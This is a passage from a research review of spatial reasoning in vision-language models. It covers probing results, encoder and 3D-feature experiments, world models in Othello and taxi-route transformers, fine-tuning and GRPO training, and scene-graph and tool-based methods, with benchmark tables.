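They call this a readout-routing bottleneck: the answer is present in the activations but does not reach the output.

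To find where a repair would have to happen, the researchers fine-tuned different parts of each model on 1,000 Sophon examples. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains small additions to the original weights without changing them. Training the last five layers of the language model produced between −3% and 17% of the gain from training the whole language model. Training only the earlier layers produced 96% to 102% of that gain and brought three of the four models to between 82% and 86% accuracy. Training the vision encoder alone did little. When they trained everything, removing the encoder's changes afterwards moved accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

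This locates the repair only roughly, somewhere before the last five layers. That range covers 23 of 28 layers in two of the models and 27 of 32 in the others, or more than four-fifths of the language model.

### Does Sophon show that no capability is missing?

Gazak and colleagues suggest that these models' failures in spatial reasoning come from a routing problem rather than a capability gap. Their evidence is good for shifts and changes of scale, where the encoder probes scored 97% to 100%. For rotation, the same probes scored only 57% to 78%, with chance at 50%. The average of 83% to 85% obscures this difference. The probes on the language model tested left against right, so they provide no evidence about rotation.

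The text control has a similar limitation. A larger Qwen model's accuracy on rotation questions rose from 56% to 95.8% when it received coordinates, but it only had to judge whether the two sets were aligned. A model can do that by checking whether the two lists of numbers differ, without working out the direction of rotation.

Training did not close the gap either. After training on 1,000 examples of rotation alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored 51% on the direction of rotation, and its accuracy on shifts fell from 47% to 30.5%. Even Claude Opus 4.6 reached only 54%. The points do contain the information, because people's estimates of the angle on polar grids correlated with the true values at 0.69. On x–y grids the correlation was only 0.20, so people also found some of these questions very hard.

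The repair also doesn't transfer well. Fine-tuning Qwen only on x–y grids raised its accuracy on them from 55.4% to 93.0%, but its accuracy on polar grids barely changed, from 50.8% to 51.7%. If training had merely connected a general sense of direction to the output, more of the gain would probably have carried over. Vocabulary may explain part of the failure, since polar questions use words such as "inward" that the x–y examples never taught, and the tuned model did answer polar questions with x–y words. Training on polar grids transferred better, raising the x–y score to 77.6%.

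The tuned models' scores also fell by 11 to 30 points when the colours were new, and three of the four models lost 17 to 26 points when red and blue swapped roles. A model that had learned to report a relation between two sets of points should not depend so much on their colours. Fine-tuning more likely taught the models to link particular patterns to particular words, using information that was already in the activations for shifts and scale but was weak for rotation.

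### Swapping the vision encoder

Sophon's encoder results concern very simple pictures. For ordinary photographs, a more direct test is to replace the encoder and leave the rest of the model alone. Alam, Murali and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spatial Reasoning Is Not a Free Lunch*, building versions of LLaVA-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, around four encoders. Three of them, CLIP (the usual choice), SigLIP and SigLIP2, learn mainly to match whole images with captions. The fourth, AIMv2, is also trained to generate the image. They trained each version with and without two-dimensional position encoding, which tells the language model the row and column of each image patch instead of only its place in a sequence.

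Alam and colleagues conclude that the encoder strongly shapes spatial performance and that AIMv2 brings the most consistent improvement. Their scores support the first claim better than the second. AIMv2 raised accuracy on CountBenchQA, a counting test, from 46.8% to 73.9%. Of the other six benchmarks, it scored higher than the CLIP version on two, by less than half a point each, and lower on four. They describe AIMv2 as the best version on CV-Bench's two-dimensional questions, but they report 49.0% for CLIP and 46.6% for AIMv2.

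Two-dimensional position encoding was no more reliable. Across four encoders and seven benchmarks, it raised the score in 11 cases and lowered it in 17. With every encoder, scores rose on VSR, where the model judges whether a sentence about a spatial relation is true of a picture, and fell on both counting tests and a test on top-down maps. Alam and colleagues report one score per version and no margin of error, so the smaller differences may be noise. One encoder had a large effect on counting, but there is no sign that a better encoder or position code fixes spatial answers in general.

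### When a probe succeeds and the model still fails

A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) demonstrates this in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's judgments of direction from a viewer's position. Probes read all three axes (left–right, up–down and near–far) with more than 70% accuracy. The researchers then replaced each picture with a grey rectangle of the same size. Left–right answers got worse, as expected if the model was using the picture. Up–down answers didn't depend on the picture, even though the probes read that axis best. Near–far answers improved, because the model had been using a real depth cue backwards and scoring below chance. The broader pattern held across fourteen models.

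Probe results also depend on which activations are probed. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) asked two kinds of VLM which of two objects was closer. On computer-generated scenes, a probe at the last position before the answer could hardly predict which object was closer, but a second probe on the same activations predicted the correct answer letter 91.3% of the time in a Qwen model and 85.3% in LLaVA-OneVision. By that point the network seems to represent the relation mainly as a choice of letter. The depth order was easier to decode from the difference between the activations for the two objects, but the models still often answered wrongly.

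Editing the activations is a stronger test than reading them, because it shows whether the answer changes in response. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, Wang and Xu (2026) inserted spatial directions at different layers of ten VLMs, and the answer scores changed only when the insertion was in the middle or deeper layers. Asking for a written chain of thought suppressed the immediate effect in most of the models. In *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, Wang and Gao (2026) found a part of the activation space that represents which places in a scene are near each other. Colour and shape largely obscure it, but it does control the model's spatial answers.

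### Maps inside sequence models

Networks that have never seen a picture can also represent a state correctly and still give a wrong answer about it. The search for such states began with the Othello experiments. The original study, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), recovered the board with nonlinear probes, which can do some computation of their own. Linear probes worked later, after the labels were changed to "mine" and "yours".

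A probe could guess most of the board from the list of moves without knowing the state, because a square stays filled once played and a disc changes only in colour, when an opponent captures it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore counted only how far the probes exceeded the accuracy available to someone who remembers every move but ignores all captures. The evidence for an internal board was strongest with the "mine" and "yours" labels. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the Othello work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples.

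The main challenge to this line of evidence came from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They pointed out that predicting legal moves is a weak test. Their example is a version of Connect Four in which play continues until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

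In the main experiment, transformers learned to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan, on a graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin and a destination, followed by a list of turns. One network trained on shortest routes, a second on shortest routes with some noise, and a third on random walks. All three did very well on the usual tests. Their top prediction was a legal turn almost every time, and a linear probe identified the current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases.

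Vafa and colleagues added a test they call compression. Two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same continuations. A network that allows a continuation after only one of them does not represent them as the same state. A perfect map scores 1. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, the noisy version 0.05 and the random-walk version 0.50.

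The street map that researchers reconstructed from the random-walk network's routes contained streets with impossible directions and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. Adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one, so random errors don't explain the result. The researchers also tested detours by forcing the networks to take the least likely legal turn. Doing this 1% of the time cut the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network from 99% to 66%, and doing it 10% of the time cut the share to 6%. For the random-walk network, 93% of routes were still valid when half the turns were forced, but only 51% were valid when three-quarters were forced.

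The original study concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas disagree in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), after re-examining the network trained on random walks. They found a distinct pattern of activation for nearly every intersection, and could read the current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of them. They then edited the activations to encode a different intersection near the goal. In 200 tests, the network took the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. So the network uses its map to choose turns. A separate signal encodes the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

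On this account, the model fails because it loses track of its position. It represents thousands of intersections in a small part of its activations, where their patterns overlap. After 60 or more turns, if the goal is still at least 20 turns away, the signal for the true position weakens and the signal for another intersection can replace it. This situation makes up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test. Beckmann and colleagues also examined the activations for 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations for both routes represented the correct shared intersection. The errors arose later, as the model continued the routes.

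Repeatedly reinforcing the correct position during the tests raised the share of legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3%, successful detours from 63.1% to 71.9% and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. That supports the diagnosis, but 28% of detours still failed and the compression score stayed well below 1. A network that can use its map only on familiar kinds of journey also doesn't know the city in the sense most people mean.

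Their reply doesn't explain away the failures of the other two networks. Only 12.7% of intersections were readable with 90% accuracy in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on noisy shortest routes. Both failed on almost all detours. The training data seem to matter most, and the same pattern appears in Othello. In tests by Vafa and colleagues, a network trained on random synthetic games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert games and shortest routes cover only a narrow set of states, so a network can predict them well without learning the rest.

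### Seeing, extracting, tracking and answering

These experiments let us compare four possible causes of failure. The encoder may lose spatial detail, the model may fail to turn a layout into usable facts, it may lose track of those facts as it works, or it may represent the state correctly and still give the wrong answer.

The encoder is not the main cause of failures on coarse geometry. The Sophon probes support this, as does *CueClash* (2026), which measured how much depth information survives in two Qwen3-VL models. A linear regression on the vectors passed to the language model explained 86% of the variation in depth, but the maps the models drew lost much of this information. Both studies looked for direction or depth, though, not for the fine detail that decides many topological questions, such as a one-pixel gap in a fence or the narrow bands across the holes in MindTopo. The encoder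 may well be part of the problem for rotation, which probes recovered only weakly.

The strongest single result supports the explanation that models fail to extract usable facts. DeepSeek rose from 40% to 74% on hard Bridges puzzles when only the notation changed. But the same change did not help on hard Loopy or hard Galaxies puzzles, and it hurt performance on Undead.

Errors in state tracking explain the taxi network's illegal turns, and inconsistencies planted in the board lowered DeepSeek's score on Undead by 11.7 points. In both settings, supplying the correct state fixed only part of the problem. DeepSeek still failed to solve half of its hard Bridges puzzles after the board tools removed every invalid board, so it must also have been choosing badly among legal moves.

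The last cause, failure to turn a represented state into an answer, is well documented for left–right shifts and changes of scale in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. It probably explains less in the largest models, which already answer most of those questions. Rotation is the exception: when Claude Opus 4.6 described a rotation in words before answering, its final answer contradicted the description 56% of the time, compared with 4% for shifts. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a version of this problem in which models fail to combine information about individual items. Before a VLM began its answer, probes identified which items belonged in the correct solution more accurately than they predicted whether the whole answer would be right. The probes also identified individual items less accurately as the number of candidates grew.

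Fixing one of these causes may not fix the others. Giving a model coordinates instead of a picture would help if it can't extract the layout, and using a program to store the board's state would help if the model loses track of it. Neither would be enough for a model that represents the state correctly but still outputs the wrong word.

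## Training experiments

In the Sophon experiments, fine-tuning taught small models to report shifts that their activations already encoded, but the models lost much of the skill on new layouts and colours. To improve spatial reasoning more broadly, researchers mostly use three methods, sometimes together. They train on large sets of generated spatial questions, add features from a network that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions, or use reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers. All three can raise scores on questions like those in the training data. Brown and colleagues showed that models can make much of that gain without the video, so a better measure is the gain on a test the method was not designed for.

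### Large sets of spatial questions

One possible cause of the weakness is that image captions rarely describe space. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Beyond*, found common spatial prepositions in only 0.22% of the captions in LAION-2B, a collection of more than two billion captioned images. SpatialVLM (2024) was an early attempt to fill this gap. It used depth-estimation software to turn internet photographs into rough three-dimensional point clouds, and generated about two billion questions about pairs of objects.

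Later projects rely more on rooms that people have scanned and labelled. For *Cambrian-S*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built VSI-590K, a set of 590,667 questions from ten sources. A program used the labels to fill in question templates, such as how many chairs a room has or which of two objects is nearer to a third. More questions came from simulated homes and from web videos that other models had labelled.

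Training on such questions is usually supervised, which means that it minimises

loss = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | I, q, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁),

where I is the picture or video, q is the question and yⱼ is the jth token of the correct answer. This makes the correct answer more probable, but nothing in the formula depends on how the model arrives at it.

Training on VSI-590K raised the VSI-Bench score of Yang and colleagues' baseline model from 28.5 to 63.2. The same training had little effect on two single-image tests, where the score went from 54.5 to 54.0 on 3DSR and from 73.5 to 77.9 on CV-Bench.

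Similarity between training and test rooms may explain part of the VSI-Bench gain. VSI-Bench takes its videos from three collections of scanned rooms. Training on any one of these alone gave scores between 51.0 and 56.3, while two other collections of real rooms each gave about 41. But greater variety in the training videos could explain the difference just as well. Aria Digital Twin, one of the two other collections, supplied slightly more questions than ARKitScenes, one of VSI-Bench's sources, but it has only 183 videos, compared with 2,899 in ARKitScenes.

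Spatial training can also damage other skills. When Yang and colleagues trained their strongest starting model on VSI-590K alone, its score rose from 35.7 to 69.2 on VSI-Bench but fell from 77.0 to 55.2 on EgoSchema, a test of general video understanding. Adding general video questions to the training data restored the EgoSchema score to 77.3 but lowered the VSI-Bench score by about four points.

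Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models*, trained several models, called SenseNova-SI, on 8.5 million questions without changing their architecture. They added many questions on perspective, such as how the camera moved between two photographs, because earlier data sets had few of them. They also ran other groups' models on the same eight benchmarks, so readers can compare each trained model with the one it started from.

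The table shows the changes in points. The last column averages six benchmarks and excludes MindCube, because SenseNova-SI's training data included MindCube's training questions.

| Trained model | Main method | Starting model | Change on VSI-Bench | Average change on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial-MLLM-4B | 3D features | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +19.3 | −7.1 |
| SpaceR-7B | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +9.3 | −3.7 |
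| VST-7B, supervised version | 4.1 million questions | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +23.2 | +5.8 |
| SenseNova-SI | 8.5 million questions | InternVL3-8B | +26.7 | +9.2 |
| SenseNova-SI | 8.5 million questions | Qwen3-VL-8B | +6.9 | +1.5 |

Every model improved on VSI-Bench, but two got worse on average on the other tests. The models trained on the largest and most varied question sets did best on those tests. Transfer was clearest on MMSI-Bench, whose questions experts wrote by hand. SenseNova-SI raised InternVL3-8B's score on it from 28.0% to 43.3%, compared with 25% for guessing.

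The same data helped Qwen3-VL-8B much less, although it has a similar number of parameters. It improved on three of the six tests and got worse on the other three, including a 5.2-point drop on EmbSpatial, whose questions are about scenes from a robot's point of view. Qwen3-VL-8B started with higher scores on seven of the eight benchmarks, so some of SenseNova-SI's benefit may come from teaching what a better general model has already learned. A later version of SenseNova-SI also did little better than guessing on SpaceCast-Bench.

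To measure transfer to other benchmarks, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on new questions generated with SpaceCast-Bench's program, using different rooms. The model's score on SpaceCast-Bench rose from 34.0% to 65.7%. Its average on six outside benchmarks rose from 33.5% to 38.1%, only about a seventh as much. The largest outside gain was 10.2 points on DSI-Bench, which tests reasoning about motion in videos, while the MindCube score did not improve.

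Synthetic scenes avoid the labelling errors of room scans. For *Spatial-DISE*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) used the graphics program Blender to generate more than 12,000 puzzles about rotating, folding and assembling objects. Their software makes wrong options by changing a detail of the right one, for example by removing a part, and people check each puzzle. The labels are reliable, but training on these puzzles must still be shown to improve answers to questions from other sources.

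### Features from a 3D reconstruction network

Another approach leaves the questions alone and gives the model better input. Networks such as VGGT learn to recover camera positions and depth from ordinary pictures. Spatial-MLLM, VLM-3R and VG-LLM all pass the same pictures through the usual vision encoder and through a network of this kind, then combine the results. In the simplest version,

F = F_V + MLP(F_G),

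where F_V contains the vision encoder's vectors, F_G contains the reconstruction network's vectors, and MLP is a small network that converts the second kind into the format of the first. The reconstruction network usually stays fixed while the language model trains on spatial questions.

In *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with and without these features to find out how much they contribute. They used VSI-Bench for still rooms and DSR-Bench for scenes with moving objects.

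| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VSI-Bench | DSR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.0 | 23.5 |
| Trained on questions, no 3D features | 49.8 | 64.0 |
| Trained with 3D features simply added | 50.2 | 62.8 |
| Trained with the GeoSR method | 51.9 | 66.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from training on the questions. Adding 3D features raised the score by 0.4 points on VSI-Bench and lowered it by 1.2 points on DSR-Bench. Zhang, Shen and colleagues argue that the model can answer most training questions from the ordinary picture vectors, so training does little to make it use the 3D features. Their method, GeoSR, hides 80% of the ordinary vectors about half the time during training and adds a learned gate that controls how much of each kind the model uses at each position. It raises the score by about two points on each test.

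Other experiments are more favourable for smaller models. In *Spa3R* (2026), adding VGGT features raised a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 50.9% to 55.1% on VSI-Bench, and a method that first trains a separate spatial encoder to predict such features reached 58.6%. Rich visual detail seems to help even when it does not come from a geometry model like VGGT. When the encoder learned to predict features from DINOv3, a general image network, the model scored 56.7%, against 57.5% with VGGT as the only target.

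The benefit of fusing 3D features also disappeared with a stronger starting model. In *SpatialStack* (2026), Qwen3.5 averaged 68.52 over four benchmarks without fusion and 68.38 with 3D features fused into its vision input. Fusing the features at several layers of the language model did better. *GT-VLM* (2026) instead keeps geometry as a separate set of input tokens, linked to the image by coordinates.

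3D data can also serve as a training target, and the model then needs no extra network when it answers. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) trains the language model's layers to match the same physical point across video frames and predict its depth, without using any 3D questions. It reports gains of 18.2% on All-Angles Bench and 29.0% on VSI-Bench. Since the model never saw questions in either benchmark's style, learned answer patterns are less likely to explain these gains than the gains from VSI-590K.

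### Reinforcement learning with checked answers

Spatial questions suit reinforcement learning because a program can often check the answer. *Spatial Query Execution as Verifiable Rewards for Multi-step Spatial Reasoning* (2026) gets its answers by running a series of queries on a scene's geometry. It uses the intermediate results as worked examples for supervised training and bases rewards on the final answer. *Spatial-Zero* (2026) trains a model without a data set, as the proposer, coder and solver of its own spatial problems.

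Most of this work uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each a reward r, and the algorithm computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) ÷ (σ + δ),

where r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is its standard deviation and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training then makes answers with positive A more likely and those with negative A less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and correct answers earn 1, the average is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

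This helps explain why GRPO did much less than supervised training for Li and colleagues. It raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score on SpaceCast-Bench only from 34.0% to 37.7%, and they suggest that the tasks were too hard for the model to earn consistent rewards. Yet on the six outside benchmarks, GRPO gained 4.2 points on average, almost as much as the 4.6 from supervised training. Most of GRPO's gain came from MindCube (up 14 points) and DSI-Bench (up 10.5), and two of the six scores fell slightly. Supervised training's large advantage on SpaceCast-Bench therefore mostly did not carry over to other benchmarks.

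Other results are mixed. The CurveBench training run raised the model's score by ten points on easy pictures but barely raised it on hard ones. Cai and colleagues trained a model to write out maps of object positions and then applied GRPO, after which its score on VSI-Bench questions fell from 49.2 to 43.1. They found that long written reasoning about space often contained contradictions.

A model can earn a reward for the right answer without having looked at the right thing. SpaceR partly addresses this by also rewarding correct object coordinates, according to *SpaceEra++* (2026). *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), based on more than thirty GRPO runs, describes "grounding corrosion". After long training on real images that also updated the vision encoder, models became worse at locating and reading things in a picture but kept their benchmark gains.

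### Training on topology

The largest published attempt to train topological skills is part of MindTopo. Ge and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a 2-billion-parameter model, separately on five reasoning tasks and four planning tasks, using only Easy puzzles. They set aside 10% of the puzzles for validation and 10% for testing, and simplified Bead by using fewer beads.

In supervised training, the target was the answer without any reasoning. For planning, the target was a complete list of moves, which the model had to produce from the first picture alone. This is harder in one respect than the benchmark's own planning tasks, where the model sees a new picture after every move, so the two sets of planning scores are not comparable. In reinforcement learning, a correct answer or a successful list of moves earned 1, a wrong answer or a list that failed, even narrowly, earned 0, and output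 that the program could not read earned −0.1.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, the model was trained with reinforcement learning on the other four reasoning tasks but never on the task being tested.

| Task | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised, then reinforcement | Trained on other tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Maze | 9.2 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 13.5 | 8.2 |
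| Knots | 11.2 | 75.5 | 42.7 | 79.6 | 15.5 |
| Assembly | 32.1 | 57.4 | 38.5 | 53.4 | 31.3 |
| Bead | 9.3 | 41.7 | 34.7 | 53.0 | 26.5 |
| Sheep | 9.4 | 51.0 | 25.3 | 58.2 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning average | 14.2 | 47.9 | 30.3 | 51.5 | 18.1 |
| Untangle | 0.8 | 11.8 | 15.4 | 17.4 | |
| Swap | 0.0 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 7.4 | |
| One Stroke | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.5 | |
| Pipe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | |
| Planning average | 0.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 6.3 | |

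Supervised training followed by reinforcement learning raised average reasoning accuracy from 14.24% to 51.53%, but raised planning success only from 0.20% to 6.33%. Ge and colleagues conclude that training teaches recurring visual patterns, such as the layer of fence around a sheep, more readily than the structure of a whole scene. The maze results fit this conclusion, because connectivity depends on the whole maze.

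The training design might also explain the maze results. Ge and colleagues trained the model to answer immediately, which leaves it very few passes through the network. They never trained it on the written searches that Ma and Sojoudi proved a small transformer can learn. The 14.1% ceiling therefore applies to answer-only training of a small model, and a different training target might raise it.

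Similarly, the model could not learn Pipe from the reward scheme alone. The untrained model solved no Pipe puzzles, so its attempts would rarely, if ever, have included a success for GRPO to reinforce. Supervised training, which supplied correct lists of moves, also failed on Pipe.

Transfer between tasks was weak. Training on four of the five tasks improved scores on the remaining one in only two cases, Bead and Knots. The gain on Bead was about two-thirds of what reinforcement learning on Bead itself achieved. On the other three tasks, scores stayed the same or fell. Ge and colleagues also tested the resulting models on three tasks that none had trained on. Scores on 3D Maze stayed within two percentage points of the original 18.4%, Hole rose from 0.1% to at most 8.4%, and Origami Point fell from 19.6% to between 0.4% and 6.5%.

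### The dispute over scaling

Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that spatial reasoning will not emerge just from scaling up existing architectures and training methods. They point out that captions contain few spatial words, that models usually flatten an image into a one-dimensional sequence of patches, and that each token can normally draw only on earlier ones, although the parts of a picture have no natural order. They call for changes to the training data, the architecture and the way models reason.

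Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after building Cambrian-S, which did poorly on their new tests of hours-long video despite its spatial training. Those tests are weak evidence, because a simple program can almost perfectly solve the one that involves recalling where an object appeared. *Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (2025) describes the program, which examines each frame separately and has no language model or long-term memory. Cai and colleagues offer better evidence, since the gains from their 8.5 million questions diminished as the data grew.

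The main opposing evidence is that general models have overtaken specialised ones. In a comparison by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 scored 61.0% on SpatialGen-Bench, against 45.8% for SpaceR and 32.8% for Spatial-MLLM. *Enhancing MLLM Spatial Understanding via Active 3D Scene Exploration for Multi-Perspective Reasoning* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 65.1% on 3DSR, compared with 58.4% for SpatialLLM-8B, the best specialised model. On MindTopo, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning score was more than double that of GPT-5.6-Sol, released earlier in 2026.

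These comparisons do not isolate the effect of scale. The specialised models have 4 to 8 billion parameters and build on older systems. On SpatialGen-Bench, the gap nearly disappears when they are compared with a general model of similar size, InternVL3.5-8B, which scores 46.3%. OpenAI and Google also do not publish what their models train on. GPT-6 Astra may have improved because it is larger, because it reasons for longer, or because OpenAI trained it on millions of generated spatial puzzles. The last explanation would support Zhang, Li and colleagues' call for better spatial data.

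The results do count against the stronger claim that general models will stay poor at spatial reasoning unless someone redesigns them for it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99% on easy mazes, though its failures on the hardest fences and boards mean the claim isn't ruled out.

Small-model studies can show that a skill is learnable from certain data, or that a training gain does not transfer under controlled conditions, but they are a poor guide to what larger models cannot learn. The 2-billion-parameter model stayed at or below 14.1% on mazes after training, while GPT-5.6-Sol, which has had no published training on MindTopo, solved 60% of the benchmark's easy mazes. The smaller gains of Qwen3-VL-8B from SenseNova-SI's data suggest that successes may not carry over either. Cai and colleagues trained 2- and 8-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3 on the same questions. Both improved similarly on measurement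 and simple relations, but the smaller model fell far behind on perspective-taking. Nobody has published a comparable series that extends to frontier-size models.

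## Experiments with maps, coordinates and external tools

Researchers have also tried writing down the spatial layout, without training the model further, so that the model or an ordinary program can work out the answer from the written record.

Suppose an observer stands at (0, 0) in a living room, measured in metres from above, and faces a television at (0, 3). A lamp stands at (2, 1). To find out whether the lamp is on the observer's left or right, take the direction to the television, (0, 3), and the direction to the lamp, (2, 1). The cross product of two flat directions (a, b) and (c, d) is a × d − b × c, which here is

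0 × 1 − 3 × 2 = −6.

A positive result would mean the lamp is on the left, and a negative one means it is on the right. The dot product, a × c + b × d, is 3, which is positive, so the lamp is in front of the observer.

A few lines of code do this without error. The hard part is getting the coordinates from a picture and choosing the right observer. How accurate the coordinates must be depends on the layout. With the observer and television where they are, the cross product is −3 times the lamp's sideways coordinate, so an estimate of the lamp's position that is off by a metre still gives "right". If the lamp stood at (0.2, 1), an error of 30 cm could reverse the answer.

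Papers on tools often treat two claims as one. The first is that exact calculation gives the right answer once someone has written the problem in a form a program can process. The second is that a model can reliably produce that form from pictures. There is far more evidence for the first claim.

### Ways of writing a scene down

The simplest record is a list of objects with their coordinates. A cognitive map often rounds the coordinates to grid cells. A scene graph has a node for each object, usually with its size and position, and links for relations such as "left of" or "inside".

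Rounding and relation words both lose detail. Li and Yu (2026), in *From Hallucination to Grounding*, wrote a program that uses a scene graph to answer questions of the form "standing at A and facing B, where is C?" It turns relation words into directions, so it places a lamp that is to the right of the observer and further away at 45 degrees, although the lamp in the living room is at 63 degrees. With correct graphs, the program still answers about 95% of their questions correctly, and all its failures are on the two question types that require imagining a viewpoint or a new object.

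Whoever writes the record must also choose the frame of reference. *Geometrically Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) has a VLM state the frame and the quantity it needs before it calls any tool. According to the paper's supplement, omitting the frame lowered the score by 6.6 points, while omitting the quantity lowered it by only 1.2. The egocentric bias that SpinBench measured is also a failure in choosing the frame.

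A formal geometry language goes further, because a program can prove things in it. The best-known system that does this is Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024). Someone first translates an Olympiad problem into statements such as "these three points lie on a line", and a deduction engine applies fixed rules to derive new facts. If the engine gets stuck, a language model trained on about 100 million synthetic examples suggests an extra point or line, and the engine tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past Olympiad problems, and its 2025 successor solved 42 of 50.

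Olympiad geometry no longer requires such an engine. In July 2025, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, including the geometry problem, working from the ordinary problem text. Neither result is strong evidence of how well models reason about photographs, because an Olympiad problem states every relevant relation in words.

### What a correct map adds

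In *GraFT*, Du, Ropero and colleagues (2026) compared exact tools with other forms of help on the five kinds of VSI-Bench question that depend on measurement or counting. They gave two models a scene graph of each room, which came either from human annotations or from software that reconstructs the scene and detects its objects. The model either read the graph as text and did its own arithmetic, or called a tool that computed the answer from the graph. Scores are out of 100.

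| Input | GPT-o3 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 53.2 | 36.8 |
| Correct graph, model calculates | 89.3 | 55.4 |
| Correct graph, tool calculates | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Detected graph, model calculates | 56.5 | 39.3 |
| Detected graph, tool calculates | 58.0 | 56.0 |

A 7-billion-parameter model nearly matches GPT-o3 when given a correct graph and a tool. GPT-o3 scores less than five points higher with a detected graph than with the video alone.

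The 95.2 is less impressive because VSI-Bench's answer key comes from the same kind of annotations as the correct graph, so the tool largely repeats the calculation that produced the key. The drop to 58.0 is more informative, although it measures the detection software and not a VLM's own ability to formalise a scene. On the full VSI-Bench, the best version with detected graphs scored 51.4, well below the 60.5 that Gemini 3 Pro reached from video without tools.

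Other experiments give conflicting results on whether a correct map helps when the model has to do the reasoning. For *Theory of Space*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) generated scenes of three connected rooms with 12 objects and asked models nine kinds of question about them. When given the correct map, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered about 95% correctly. But *ViSRA* (2026) reports that correct cognitive maps were largely ineffective on most question types in a subset of VSI-Bench, and describes a case in which adding the map changed a right answer to a wrong one.

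Differences in the questions and models probably explain most of this conflict. The maps in *Theory of Space* contain everything its questions need, including which way each object faces, and one of its nine tasks is to report the map. The models it tests are also strong reasoners. In the *GraFT* experiment, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained much less than GPT-o3 from reading a correct graph as text, so a weaker model may be unable to do the arithmetic.

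A map can also work better when it leaves out irrelevant objects. Du and colleagues gave GPT-o3 correct top-down pictures of scene layouts and asked it about relative direction. The model scored 52.8% when the picture showed every object in the scene and 91.3% when it showed only the objects in the question. Rotating the picture so that the observer faced the top added four points. *When More Is Less* (2026), a study of three families of VLMs, likewise found that adding spatial information to a prompt does not necessarily improve the answers.

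### MindCube and maps drawn from a few views

*Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindCube, a benchmark of 21,154 questions. A model sees a few photographs of one place and answers questions about objects that are out of sight in some of them. The best of 17 models got 47.6% right, compared with about 32% for guessing. Wang, Yin and colleagues then tested several kinds of help on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, using 1,050 of the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

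| What the model does | Untrained | After supervised training | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 37.8 | 52.7 | |
| Receives a correct map and answers at once | 32.0 | | |
| Receives a correct map, reasons, then answers | 41.4 | | |
| Reasons in words, then answers | 40.5 | 55.4 | 59.1 |
| Draws its own map, reasons, then answers | 41.3 | 57.8 | 61.3 |

When the untrained model had to answer at once, a correct map lowered its score to about the level of guessing. When it could reason first, the map helped slightly. The standard error of a difference between two of these scores is about two points, so the drop is probably real, but the untrained model's gains could be due to chance.

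Wang, Yin and colleagues conclude that a model benefits most from building a map itself and reasoning over it. The ranking in the table is consistent with this, but the maps account for little of the improvement. Supervised training with maps and reasoning raised the score by 20 points, while training on the questions and answers alone raised it by 15. Drawing a map added 2.4 points over reasoning in words after supervised training, and 2.2 after reinforcement learning.

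The maps were often wrong. Before training, at most 7.4% had every relation between objects right, and after the model was trained to draw a map and reason over it, 35.3% did. Training it to draw the map and then answer directly produced more correct maps (45.5%) but fewer correct answers (54.3%). The fully trained model also got worse at questions where the camera turns on the spot, scoring 29.5% compared with 34.0% before any training.

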